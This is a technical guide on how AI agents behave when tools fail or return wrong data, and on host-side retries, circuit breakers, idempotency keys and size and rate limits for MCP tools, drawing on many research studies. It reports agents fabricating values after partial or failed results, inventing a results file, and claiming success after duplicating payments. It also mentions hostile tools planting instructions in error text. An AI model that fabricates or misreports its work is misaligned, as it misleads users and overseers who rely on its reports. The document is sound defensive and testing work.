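Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks in 1,920 runs, some of which included one of four tool faults. Three faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. The fourth changed the content of a result but kept its format, for example by altering a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit error, 58.8 per cent of runs with altered content and 26.8 per cent of runs in which the call had worked properly. Some of the 58.8 per cent may therefore have been false alarms.

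Wrong values added only about half a step to the average run and had no clear effect on the final state of files or bookings. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value can still change what the agent tells the user. A test that checks only the state of the system would therefore miss many fabrications.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when the prompt warned of tool failures, nine models recovered from faults that produced no error message about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit errors. Larger models did not close the gap. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery.

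*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model is asked for a single value, such as an account balance, and its tool returns nothing usable. The study counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a fabrication or a false excuse for not answering. In the main test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the answers were dishonest when the tool's response was marked as an error, but 45.3 per cent were dishonest when the response was marked as successful and contained a redacted placeholder.

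Truncated responses led to only 3.5 per cent, which seems to conflict with the high fabrication rate in RetryRealistic. The difference probably comes from the questions. An agent has no account balance to report if the response breaks off before it, but it can still calculate a total from half a revenue table. Tests for truncated data should therefore include sums, counts and rankings as well as single values.

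The type of question may also explain why some prompts work better than others. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result, which made no clear difference. Sethi and colleagues required the agent to state, before answering, whether it had retrieved a usable value, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. But every tool response in their test was unusable, so an agent that always reported failure would have had a perfect score. An operator who adds this requirement should also test it with working tools and count how often the agent rejects good data. The requirement would probably help less with a partial table, because the agent may report success without noticing that data is missing.

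### Outdated data

AgentCheck has 120 scenarios, 10 for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia ran them on five agents. The best, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105, and the weakest, which used Llama-3.3-70B, passed 77. All five did worst on the 40 scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, where the DeepSeek agent passed 29 and the Llama agent passed 13. The DeepSeek agent passed only 5 of the 10 scenarios with outdated data.

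In one of these scenarios, the agents had to give India's current population, using the most recent figure available. The tool returned 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the agents presented the old figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure.

The researchers then tried several fixes on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10. On outdated data, it scored 4 without a fix and 3 or 4 with each fix. Retrying doesn't help if the tool returns the same old value, and outdated data can pass a format check. The agent or the host has to compare the date of the data with the date the task requires. The researchers wrote the outdated-data scenarios themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis, so the scores are not a reliable guide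 to how agents would perform on real data.

Newer models seem to have the same weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers in web search results with outdated values or ones easily confused with the correct answers. Fourteen models repeated the false value in 68 per cent of cases on average. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in roughly half of cases. In a separate test, prompting six models to verify conflicting results reduced the rate from 75 to 70 per cent, and labelling the results as unreliable had about the same effect.

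Some of this trust is reasonable, because people give agents web search to make up for the model's own knowledge going out of date. An agent that always preferred its own knowledge would still name the previous officeholder after a new one was elected. But even on questions the models had answered correctly without searching, they repeated false values in 56 per cent of cases on average.

### Whether the agent had evidence of the fault

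An agent that ignores evidence of a fault needs a different fix from one that never received any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this distinction in agents running on GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 models. In one test, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report. The agent had the evidence beforehand in only 17.

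Agents might therefore have avoided most of these failures by reading the reservation again before telling the user that the change was complete. With a cue to do so, they relied on the false report in 76 of 115 matched runs, compared with all 115 without the cue.

In another test, the tool returned a reservation whose return date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs, although a few lines of code in the host could have caught the conflict.

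He and colleagues also found that automated graders often confuse the presence of a fault with reliance on it. One grader had a description of the fault but still marked as failures 16 of the 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information. Anyone who uses a model to grade such tests should check a sample by hand, including runs in which the agent handled the fault well.

### Checks the host can make

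Detecting a wrong value requires something to compare it with. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how unexpected altered tool responses were to a small model, Qwen3-8B. A false payment identifier stood out in 30 of 31 cases where the correct one had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. The host can make some comparisons before passing the data to the model.

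| Fault | What to compare | Sign of a problem in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Partial list | Rows received and a separate count | The tool returns 200 invoices, but the database holds 400 |
| Malformed value | The value and its allowed format and range | An invoice is due before its issue date |
| Outdated value | The date of the data and a maximum age | Last week's payments appear in an answer about today |
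| False report of success | The report and the stored record | An invoice is still open after the tool reports closing it |
| Contradictory values | Two independent sources | The ledger and the bank show different payments |

When a check fails, the host should send the model an explicit error instead of the data. Sethi and colleagues suggest making hidden failures visible in this way. The RetryRealistic experiment with different responses supports the idea, since agents fabricated less than half as often after a denial as after partial data. A host that shortens large results to save tokens should also label them as incomplete, or it will create the partial-data fault.

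These checks are much weaker if the same server supplies both the data and the value used to check it. An attacker who controls the invoicing server can return 200 invoices and report that there are only 200. For important totals, the operator needs a count from a system that the server cannot change.

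## Testing timeouts and errors, and setting rules for retries

When a tool call fails, the agent can repeat it, change it, try another tool or give up. Repeating the call wastes time unless the fault is temporary. If a payment went through even though the call appeared to fail, repeating the call pays the supplier twice.

### What the host should tell the model

When a call fails, the host gets a late answer, an error instead of a result, or no answer. The host can't distinguish a slow answer from no answer while it is waiting, so every call needs a timeout, which limits how long the host waits.

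The fault behind a timeout or error can be temporary, intermittent or permanent. A temporary fault clears up on its own, as when the invoicing server finishes restarting. An intermittent fault comes and goes, perhaps because one of several servers is broken. A permanent fault, such as a revoked password, lasts until someone fixes it. A single failure often isn't enough to tell which kind of fault caused it. The host usually has more evidence than the model, because it has the error code, the waiting time and the results of other agents' calls to the same tool.

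| What the host observes | What it should tell the model | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A late but complete answer | The result and the time it was produced | The model continues |
| An error that often clears, such as an overloaded service | Nothing at first, then that the tool is unavailable for now | The host retries, then the model tries another source or reports the failure |
| Calls that fail only some of the time | How many attempts failed, if none succeeded | The host retries within its limit |
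| An error that names a wrong argument | The error and the argument to correct | The model makes a corrected call |
| Refused access or a missing tool | That repeating the call will not help | The model tells the user |
| No answer to a request for data | Nothing at first, then that no data arrived | The host retries within its limit |
| No answer to a payment or other change | That the change may or may not have happened | The host checks the record before anyone repeats the call |

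The host should handle ordinary retries so that they use no tokens. If the model retries with 50,000 tokens of history, each attempt costs 40 cents without caching or 2 cents with it, at the prices used earlier.

### Agents whose tools stay broken

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the test faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on real bug reports. They collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used a language model to classify 57,240 threads. The model could identify both the type and duration of the failure in 13,824 threads. Of these, 91.3 per cent described permanent faults, 8.0 per cent intermittent ones and 0.75 per cent temporary ones. About 71 per cent of the faults were explicit errors, 10 per cent were delays or missing answers, and the rest were wrong or malformed results.

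Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools and produces faults in roughly these proportions. The researchers gave 25 tasks to agents built with three frameworks, running on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. They ran each combination of task, framework and model three times without the injector, three times with it passing everything through unchanged, and three times with it producing faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 when the injector changed nothing to 3.23 when it produced faults.

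Relative to its score without faults, the 120B model did no better than the 20B model, though the margin of error was wide. It also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults (91.1 against 95.6 per cent), but about half of that gap was already there in runs without faults. The experiment tested only these two models, with a context window of just 16,000 tokens, so it doesn't show that the strongest current models would do equally badly.

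The drop in scores is also a poor measure of how badly the agents behaved. A permanent fault usually began at the first tool call and affected every later call to any tool, so in the most common case, a permanent error, the agent had no working tools for the whole task. One agent reported that it could not use its map tool, offered to try a different approach, and scored zero. Another did unit conversions from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. An operator who repeats the experiment should break one tool at a time and count honest reports of failure separately.

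The study provides little evidence on whether retries work, because only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent. Temporary faults are probably much more common in practice than in the study, since people rarely file a bug report about an error that disappears a second later.

In the reasoning the researchers examined, no agent worked out whether a fault was temporary or permanent. After all three of its tools denied it access, one agent noted that it might lack permission but kept trying until it ran out of turns. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest series was 12 calls, and the most resource-intensive of these runs used 52 tool calls and about 108,000 tokens.

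The framework seemed to affect how an agent responded to a fault more than the size of the model did. Agents that planned several calls at once switched to a different tool 68 per cent of the time. Agents built with LangChain stopped calling tools and answered in 44 per cent of cases, and those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK did so in 49 per cent. An operator should therefore test the framework and model together.

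### Temporary faults, and faults at the model provider

Agents do much better when faults are temporary. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) made about 17.5 per cent of tool calls fail. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs when the faults were timeouts and 75 of 80 when they were rate-limit errors, where some agents abandoned the task instead of waiting. The difference of four runs is small, and the models tested, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old. One agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and another with an added step for reflecting on failures recovered from 35 of 52, so there is no sign that the reflection helped.

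The model provider can fail too. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a Datadog survey in which 5 per cent of model calls returned errors. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), injects faults into the provider's replies instead of the tools' responses. On short programming tasks, these faults lowered the success rate of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the agent's design. Agents retried after server errors and timeouts, but they accepted truncated replies as complete, and these did the most damage.

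In the project page's figures, MapCoder did worst with all four models tested, but the order of the other three agents varied. This contradicts the statement there that the agents ranked in the same order with every model. MapCoder is a pipeline in which each stage builds on the output of an earlier one. The host should apply its timeouts, retry limits and completeness checks to model calls as well as tool calls.

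### How the delivery of an error changes recovery

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether agents using 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, act differently when the same failure reaches them in a different form. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the argument if the error named one, or stop and tell the user if retrying could not help.

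In the first study, the models often made the wrong choice when the tool response contained only the error. After a temporary error, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. Adding one sentence of guidance to the tool response, such as that retrying the same call should succeed, helped five of the six. Four of them did better still when the error and the guidance appeared in a user message.

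Removing the failed call from the history made little difference to most models but a large difference to Llama-3.3-70B. When an ordinary tool response reported an error that no retry could fix, this model stopped in 95 per cent of cases. It stopped in only 2 per cent when the researchers deleted the failed call and described it in a user message, and in 100 per cent when they kept the call and added the same message after it.

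The researchers also injected errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Keeping the failed call and adding the message raised the share of correct next steps by 34 percentage points, to 56 or 58 per cent, depending on the model.

In a small test with a real coding agent, a data service refused access in 12 runs. With the added message, the agent made one request per run and reported the problem every time. Without it, the agent averaged 3.8 or 7.7 requests per run, depending on the model, and in 5 of the 12 runs it wrote a results file that it must have made up.

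The software that added the messages could only infer the type of error from the error's text. On a collection of tool-failure tasks, it gave the right guidance for only 30 per cent of explicit errors and the wrong guidance for 4 per cent. Even so, success on those errors rose by 14 points with the smaller models and 10 with the larger ones. Success was another 17 to 19 points higher with a client that had the exact fault. When a host can identify why a call failed, it should therefore pass on the reason and mark the response with MCP's error flag. However, the messages made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

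*Why Retrying Fails* recommends clearing failed attempts from the history before retrying because, in its mathematical model, earlier failures make later ones more likely. This advice conflicts with the Llama result only if the model itself retries. If the host retries, a brief fault leaves no failed attempts in the history, and a persistent fault leaves one clear message.

The messages also carry a security risk. They copy the tool's error text into the user's part of the conversation, where the model may give it more authority, and a hostile tool could put instructions in that text. Woo and colleagues did not test this. A more cautious design would leave the error text in the tool response and add only a fixed sentence written by the host's developer.

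### How retries multiply

Several parts of a system may retry independently. Suppose the invoicing server tries to reach its database up to four times, the host tries to reach the server up to four times, and the model requests the same call up to four times. If the database is down, it receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries, but only four errors appear in the conversation. If each query takes 30 seconds to time out and every layer waits for the one below, the employee waits 32 minutes.

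Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a general formula. If attempts fail with probability p and each of d layers retries up to n times, the load grows by at most this factor:

((1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p))ᵈ

With three layers, three retries each and a failure probability of 0.5, the factor is about 6.6. It approaches 64 as the probability approaches 1.

The formula assumes that every layer fails at the same rate. If only the database fails, and each query has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the invoicing server succeeds within four attempts 94 per cent of the time. The layers above then rarely need to retry, and the database receives about two queries per request. Retries therefore multiply most during a complete outage, when they are least likely to succeed.

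Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five web services. When three of the services failed 60 per cent of requests, allowing up to three retries lowered the overall success rate from 55.4 to 41.5 per cent. The retries took up queue space that new requests needed. Peak load rose by only about a third, far less than the tenfold increase the formula allows, mainly because full queues rejected requests. The simulation did not involve agents, but a busy tool server can run out of queue space in the same way.

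### Attempts, delays and circuit breakers

One layer should handle all retries, and the others should pass the first error upwards. The host is usually the best choice because it has access to the task's deadline and handles calls from several agents. The operator then has to turn off automatic retries in client libraries and, where possible, in the tool server.

A few attempts are enough for most temporary faults. Suppose a task needs ten calls and each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing. With one attempt per call, all ten calls succeed in 35 per cent of tasks. With two attempts the figure is 90 per cent, with three 99 per cent, and with four 99.9 per cent, so a limit of three attempts gives nearly all the benefit of retrying.

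The delays between attempts should increase and include some randomness, so that agents that fail at the same moment don't all try again at the same moment. For example, the host could wait a random time of up to one second before the second attempt and up to two seconds before the third.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes this as a self-inflicted denial of service. In its demonstration, 100 clients switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If all of them retried every second, the provider would receive 6,000 requests a minute. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, the provider would take almost seven minutes to serve each client once, so agents that share a rate limit also need a shared queue.

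Operators should check retry settings instead of assuming that a library has sensible ones. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in 23 Python projects, of which 35 had no delay and only one used a random delay.

A retry limit applies to one call, whereas a circuit breaker can protect a tool across many calls and tasks. It has three states:

- **Closed:** the host passes calls to the tool and counts failures. If too many fail, for example half of recent calls, the breaker opens.
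- **Open:** the host refuses calls immediately, without contacting the tool. After a pause, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** the host lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

In the simulation, a breaker with these settings raised success during a spreading slowdown from 55.1 to 63.7 per cent. Success without retries was 65.4 per cent, so the breaker undid most of the harm that retries had caused. Some agent frameworks already include breakers. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that also has random retry delays and timeout propagation, which lets inner calls account for the time left for the whole request.

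The breaker should count timeouts and server errors but ignore rejections of bad arguments. Otherwise, one corrupted record could cut off a tool for every agent, and anyone able to submit such a record could do this on purpose. A breaker can also stay closed while an agent keeps retrying a single record. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 needed a limit on attempts per record, because its formatting tool may have worked well enough on other records to keep a breaker closed.

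An open circuit breaker protects the tool, but the model can still use up tokens by requesting the tool repeatedly. Each refusal should therefore include the time of the next trial call, and the host should end the task after a few refusals if there is no other source.

### Why a timeout does not prove that an action failed

Suppose the agent calls a payment tool to pay an invoice and gets no response. The request may never have arrived, or the tool may have made the payment but the confirmation was lost. The request may also still be in a queue, and the payment could go through a minute later.

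In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this uncertainty, using nine models and 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked the record before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18 per cent. When the request was still in progress, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. They checked the record, found nothing and sent a second request, and both requests went through.

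Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it. Until then, a very late request looks the same as a lost one, so the agent resends that one too. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour of waiting did not prevent all duplicates.

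When the client software retried calls automatically without informing the model, the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The host should therefore limit automatic retries to calls that read data or make changes that are safe to repeat. The agent's own report will rarely reveal a mistake, since agents reported success in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

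Checking the outside system before allowing a retry is still worthwhile. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found fewer duplicates in every tested setting when software made this check.

### What idempotency keys do and do not solve

An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the label and, if a second request arrives with the same label, returns the original result instead of acting again. This also prevents a duplicate when a request arrives late. In Li's experiment, offering keys for every change reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent of runs. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key on its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

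The host should create and attach the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a second key alongside the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time.

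An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't show whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, showed this by replaying recorded model responses through an agent runtime while causing crashes, lost replies and other faults. The full version of the runtime combined keys with a permanent log of actions and reconciliation, which means checking the outside system to find out what happened.

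In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. In 100 trials with lost or late replies, the full version again never duplicated the action, while the simpler versions did so in 66.

Without reconciliation there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. In the invoice example, the agent would not pay twice but could not tell the employee whether the supplier had been paid.

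With these protections, the full runtime processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them as complete. Xu built both the runtime and the system it acted on, and the trials reused only 24 cases, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

When a tool does not accept keys, a conditional change can offer similar protection, such as marking an invoice as paid only if it is still open. In Xu's trials with lost or late replies, even the simpler versions never duplicated such a change, because the target rejected the second attempt.

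### False errors

Retries let tasks recover from temporary faults, but they also let anyone who controls a tool create extra work by returning false errors. For example, a server can return an overload error on every call. If only the host retries, with a limit of three attempts, this at most triples the number of requests to the tool and adds no tokens. If the model also retries, each false error leads to another billed request to the model, and telling the model that a retry should succeed makes it more likely to retry.

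The host should enforce its retry limit regardless of what the error text says. If a server's response specifies a delay before the next attempt, the host should wait only as long as the task's deadline allows. A per-call limit resets with each new call, so the task also needs an overall allowance for recovery that retries cannot refill.

If a hostile server makes a payment but reports that it failed, the agent may request the payment again and pay twice. An idempotency key does not prevent this, because the hostile server can ignore it. Before retrying, the host needs to check a separate record, such as the bank's own list of payments.

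Most agents should be allowed some retries, since without them the ten-call task above would fail about two-thirds of the time. It makes sense to allow a few retries for reading data and to be much stricter with payments and other changes.

### Tests to run

AgentChaos uses four fault schedules that also work well for tools: one failure, failure on every call, random failure on 30 per cent of calls, and failure on the first three calls followed by recovery. Li's experiment adds lost confirmations and late actions. Testing these two faults requires a test system in which a duplicate payment does no harm.

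| Fault in the test tool | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| One server error, then normal service | A correct answer after one extra request, with no error in the model's history |
| Errors on the first three calls | Growing delays between attempts, then a correct answer or an honest failure |
| Random errors on 30 per cent of calls | A correct answer within the task's retry allowance |
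| Server errors on every call | The breaker opens, and the agent reports the failure |
| Refused access on every call | One request, then an honest failure |
| No answer at all | The host stops waiting on time and closes the connection |
| A payment whose confirmation never arrives | One payment in the records, and an accurate report to the user |
| A payment that goes through 90 seconds after the request | The same, even if the agent checked before the payment appeared |

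The tester should count requests at the test tool, because the host's log may omit retries made by a library. If the host allows three attempts but the test tool receives nine requests for one call, another layer is probably making three attempts for each of the host's.

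## Applying web-server limits to tool responses

Most of the standard defences that web servers use against slow, oversized and too-frequent messages also work for tool responses. The main difference is that an agent's host has to apply them to the responses to its own requests, rather than to requests from strangers.

MCP leaves most of this protection to the host. Zhang and colleagues reported their attack to the maintainers of the protocol's Python library, who closed the report because limiting what goes back into the model's context is the host application's job. The researchers also read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP servers and connection software. Only 17 had limits on tokens, context growth, calls or cost, and only one limited cost. The audit did not cover hosts or limits set during deployment, so working agents may have protections that it missed.

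### Deadlines

In a slow-connection attack such as Slowloris, a client opens many connections to a web server and sends each request so slowly that the server has no connections left for anyone else. A slow tool can tie up a host's connections in the same way. The host needs a limit on the silence between pieces of data, to catch dead connections quickly, and a limit on the whole call, because a tool that sends a trickle of data may never be silent long enough to reach the first limit. Many familiar web settings limit only the silence. nginx, a widely used web server, waits up to 60 seconds by default between two pieces of a request's body but sets no limit on the total time.

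Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), hosts should set a timeout on every request. A host may restart the clock each time the server sends a progress message, but it should still enforce a maximum total wait. Version 1 of the TypeScript software development kit (SDK) sets no maximum by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias RequestOptions*. This does no harm while progress messages do not restart the clock, which is also the default. But a developer who turns restarting on so that long jobs can finish also has to set a maximum.

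There is demand for that change. In the forum thread *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, the makers of the coding tool Cursor confirmed that its tool calls time out after 60 seconds, even if the server keeps reporting progress.

MCP does not specify a timeout length, and defaults vary widely. The voice-agent framework LiveKit waits 5 seconds for a tool's response. In LiveKit's *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a developer describes an agent that reported failures to the user even though the calendar events it had requested were created. The agent frameworks Strands Agents and LangChain wait much longer, and MCP's pre-release Python documentation lists no default limit.

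| Software | Default limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript SDK, version 1 | 60 seconds | The whole call |
| Python SDK, pre-release version 2 | None | Nothing, unless the developer sets a limit |
| Strands Agents, for background tasks | 60 seconds, and 300 seconds | Each request, restarted by progress, and the whole task |
| LangChain's MCP adapter | 300 seconds | The wait for the next event |
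| LiveKit | 5 seconds | The wait for a tool's answer |

The underlying connection may have its own timeout, and the documentation may be wrong about it. In a proposed correction to the Python SDK, the developer aryanmotgi pointed out that the documentation gave a timeout of 30 seconds for HTTP connections, while the code allowed 300 seconds for reading. Measuring the limit with a test tool that never responds is safer than relying on the documentation.

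A timeout frees the host but does not necessarily stop the tool server's work. According to Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*, version 1 of the Python SDK did not notify the server when a call timed out, so the server kept running it, but version 2 sends a cancellation. Rig, a Rust framework whose code is on Docs.rs, abandons the call only on its own side, as version 1 did. Even a server that receives a cancellation may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. If the operator also runs the tool server, a host that times out and retries can therefore leave several copies of the same search running there.

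The total deadline should start when the model calls the tool and cover everything that follows, because one tool call can involve several requests and a per-request timeout restarts with each one. As Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains, a host that loses its connection partway through a call now has to send the call again as a new request. If a server replies that it needs more input, the host repeats the call with the input attached. With the optional tasks extension, a server can also turn a call into a background job that the host has to poll.

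The operator can base a deadline on how long the tool's successful calls normally take. The 99th percentile is usually too strict for agents, because they make many calls per task. If each call has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the deadline, a task with ten calls has almost a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one. Setting the deadline at the 99.9th percentile reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. The operator can then double or triple the deadline to allow for busy days, provided that the user would still be willing to wait that long. The same reasoning applies to size limits.

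### Size before and after decompression

Servers often compress their responses. Gzip, the most common method on the web, can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so a 1 MB response could fill a gigabyte of memory when decompressed. Web developers call such a response a decompression bomb.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets no maximum size for a tool result, so the host has to set one limit for the compressed data and another for the decompressed data. It should count the bytes as they arrive and stop at either limit, because the size the server announces may be missing or wrong, and measuring the data after decompressing all of it is too late. A limit on the final size is more useful than a limit on the compression ratio, since a legitimate table with thousands of similar rows also compresses very well.

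A Word or Excel file is a compressed archive, so a host must limit the decompressed size again when it extracts text from one, even if the web response was small.

The host then needs a third limit, in tokens, on the text it passes to the model. English text has roughly four bytes per token, but long identifiers, encoded data and text in many other languages use more tokens for the same number of bytes. Images and audio need separate limits because providers do not bill them by the length of their encoded text.

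Size limits elsewhere in the system can help by accident. In a live test by Zhang and colleagues, a cap on request size stopped two of 25 attack sessions before the researchers' own safeguards could act. The host should not depend on such limits, because by the time they take effect it has already accepted the oversized result, and the task still fails.

### Parsing and schema checks

An XML document can define an abbreviation and use it inside other abbreviations. A file of less than a kilobyte can therefore expand to gigabytes when a parser replaces each abbreviation with its full text. The usual defence is to disable these definitions in the parser. MCP messages use JSON, which has no abbreviations, but a tool may return XML or an Office file, which contains XML. Some parsers also run out of memory or crash when JSON lists and objects are nested thousands of levels deep. Ordinary results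 rarely need more than about ten levels, so a limit of 20 or 30 is unlikely to block anything legitimate.

The next step is to check the result against the tool's schema, which describes the fields the result should have. The July 2026 revision of MCP allows more complicated schemas, including ones that combine many alternatives, and these can take a long time to check. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore recommends limits on a schema's depth, its number of parts or the time spent on each check. It also forbids hosts from automatically fetching parts of a schema from the network. A host can find reasonable limits by checking the schemas of all its approved tools and recording the largest and slowest.

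According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, version 2 of the TypeScript SDK automatically checks structured results when the tool declares a schema. This catches missing fields and wrong types, but a list of a million invoices can match the same schema as a list of ten. A schema can also limit the number of items or characters, but the server's owner writes the schema and may leave these limits out. The operator can add them to a private copy of the schema and check results against that.

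The schema check also covers only the structured data in a response. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as plain text for compatibility with older software, and this copy is not checked. A host that passes both copies to the model roughly doubles the number of tokens the result uses. The host should pass on only one copy and apply the token limit to everything it passes on.

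### Rate limits

Web servers limit how many requests each visitor can make, so that one visitor cannot use up the service. Shen and colleagues described MCP as having no such requirement, but its July 2026 revision does require servers to limit the rate of tool calls. This rule mainly protects the server. It specifies no maximum rate, and a hostile server can ignore it, so the host needs its own limits.

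Web servers usually count requests by network address. That doesn't work for a host, because all the calls come from the operator's own agents. The host should count calls by task, so that one stuck agent doesn't use up the other agents' share, and by tool server, so that many agents together don't overload a service.

A common method gives each task an allowance of calls that refills steadily. Suppose the allowance holds up to ten calls and gains one every two seconds. The task can then make ten calls in a burst, which suits normal work, but no more than about 1,810 in an hour. The accounting agent described earlier made more than 15,000. At its average cost of about $3.30 a call, this limit would have reduced the bill from $50,000 to about $6,000, which is still far too much. A rate limit gives people time to notice a loop but doesn't end it, so the task also needs a maximum total number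 of calls.

Hosts also need to limit messages they did not ask for. Version 1 of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK processed incoming messages one at a time. Version 2 starts a separate job for each, and the protocol's guide notes that there is no built-in limit on how many run at once. A host that does anything slow with progress messages, such as writing them to a database, should put them in a queue of limited length and drop old ones when it is full.

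### Concurrency and separate pools

A rate limit is not enough if calls become slow, because unfinished calls pile up. The average number of calls in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each takes. If agents make two searches a second and each takes one second, two are in progress on average. If the search service hangs and each call times out after 60 seconds, the number climbs to 120 at the same rate.

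On a host with 40 workers, the hung searches would occupy every worker within 20 seconds, and agents that only needed the invoicing tool would stop as well. Web developers had the same problem when one slow database took down pages that didn't use it. They gave each service its own pool of workers and connections, called a bulkhead after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship. On this host, a pool of eight for search would leave the other 32 workers free. Srivastava and colleagues include bulkheads in their agent framework, EFFGEN.

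A pool should be large enough for the busiest normal period. If an average of two calls are in progress during that period, and sometimes five, a pool of eight leaves some room. A task waiting for a place in the pool should not occupy a worker from another pool, or the pools are no longer separate. It should also not wait indefinitely, so each pool's queue needs a maximum length.

### Load shedding

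A server that accepts more work than it can handle may finish almost nothing on time. Load shedding means refusing some of the work early so that the rest can finish. It often makes little difference which requests a web server refuses, since each is short. But an agent host should refuse or postpone new tasks before it stops tasks already running, because a task that is nearly finished has already used most of its tokens. In the earlier example with ten model calls and small results, the first nine calls use 83 per cent of the input.

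The maximum length of the task queue depends on how long people are willing to wait. A host that runs 20 tasks at a time, averaging 40 seconds each, finishes 30 a minute. If users will wait up to two minutes, the queue should hold at most 60 tasks, because with a longer queue some users would wait the full two minutes and still not be served.

Some tasks must not be dropped. If thousands of security alerts arrive at once, the host can store them all with little overhead, combine duplicates and start agents on the most urgent ones first. It should also reserve some workers for urgent tasks, because priority in the queue does not help if long, unimportant tasks already occupy every worker.

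### Shortening a result without hiding the gap

When a result is too long for the model, the host can reject or shorten it. Shortening protects the budget but leaves the agent with partial data. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, partial data led agents to fabricate more than any other fault did.

The simplest protection is a marker such as "Rows 1 to 200 of 400, newest first. Incomplete: do not use for totals." The host should cut between records and put the marker before the data, where a later cut is less likely to remove it. The host should write the marker itself and note when the total comes from the server and has not been verified. The evidence for markers is indirect and mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less after an open refusal than after partial data, but they did not test labeled partial data. The warning labels that Yang and colleagues put on search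 results barely helped. A marker is still worth using because it is easy to add, but the operator should test it with questions that require a total.

Pagination splits a long result into pages that the agent can request one by one. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) defines a standard method for MCP, but it covers only lists of tools, prompts and resources (data that a server makes available), not the results of tool calls. A search tool therefore needs its own page argument. Even for these lists, the server chooses the page size, and Python servers return everything in one page unless the developer turns pagination on, according to Model Context Protocol's SDK documentation. The example in the migration guide requests pages until the server stops offering them, so a host that copies it should limit the number of pages.

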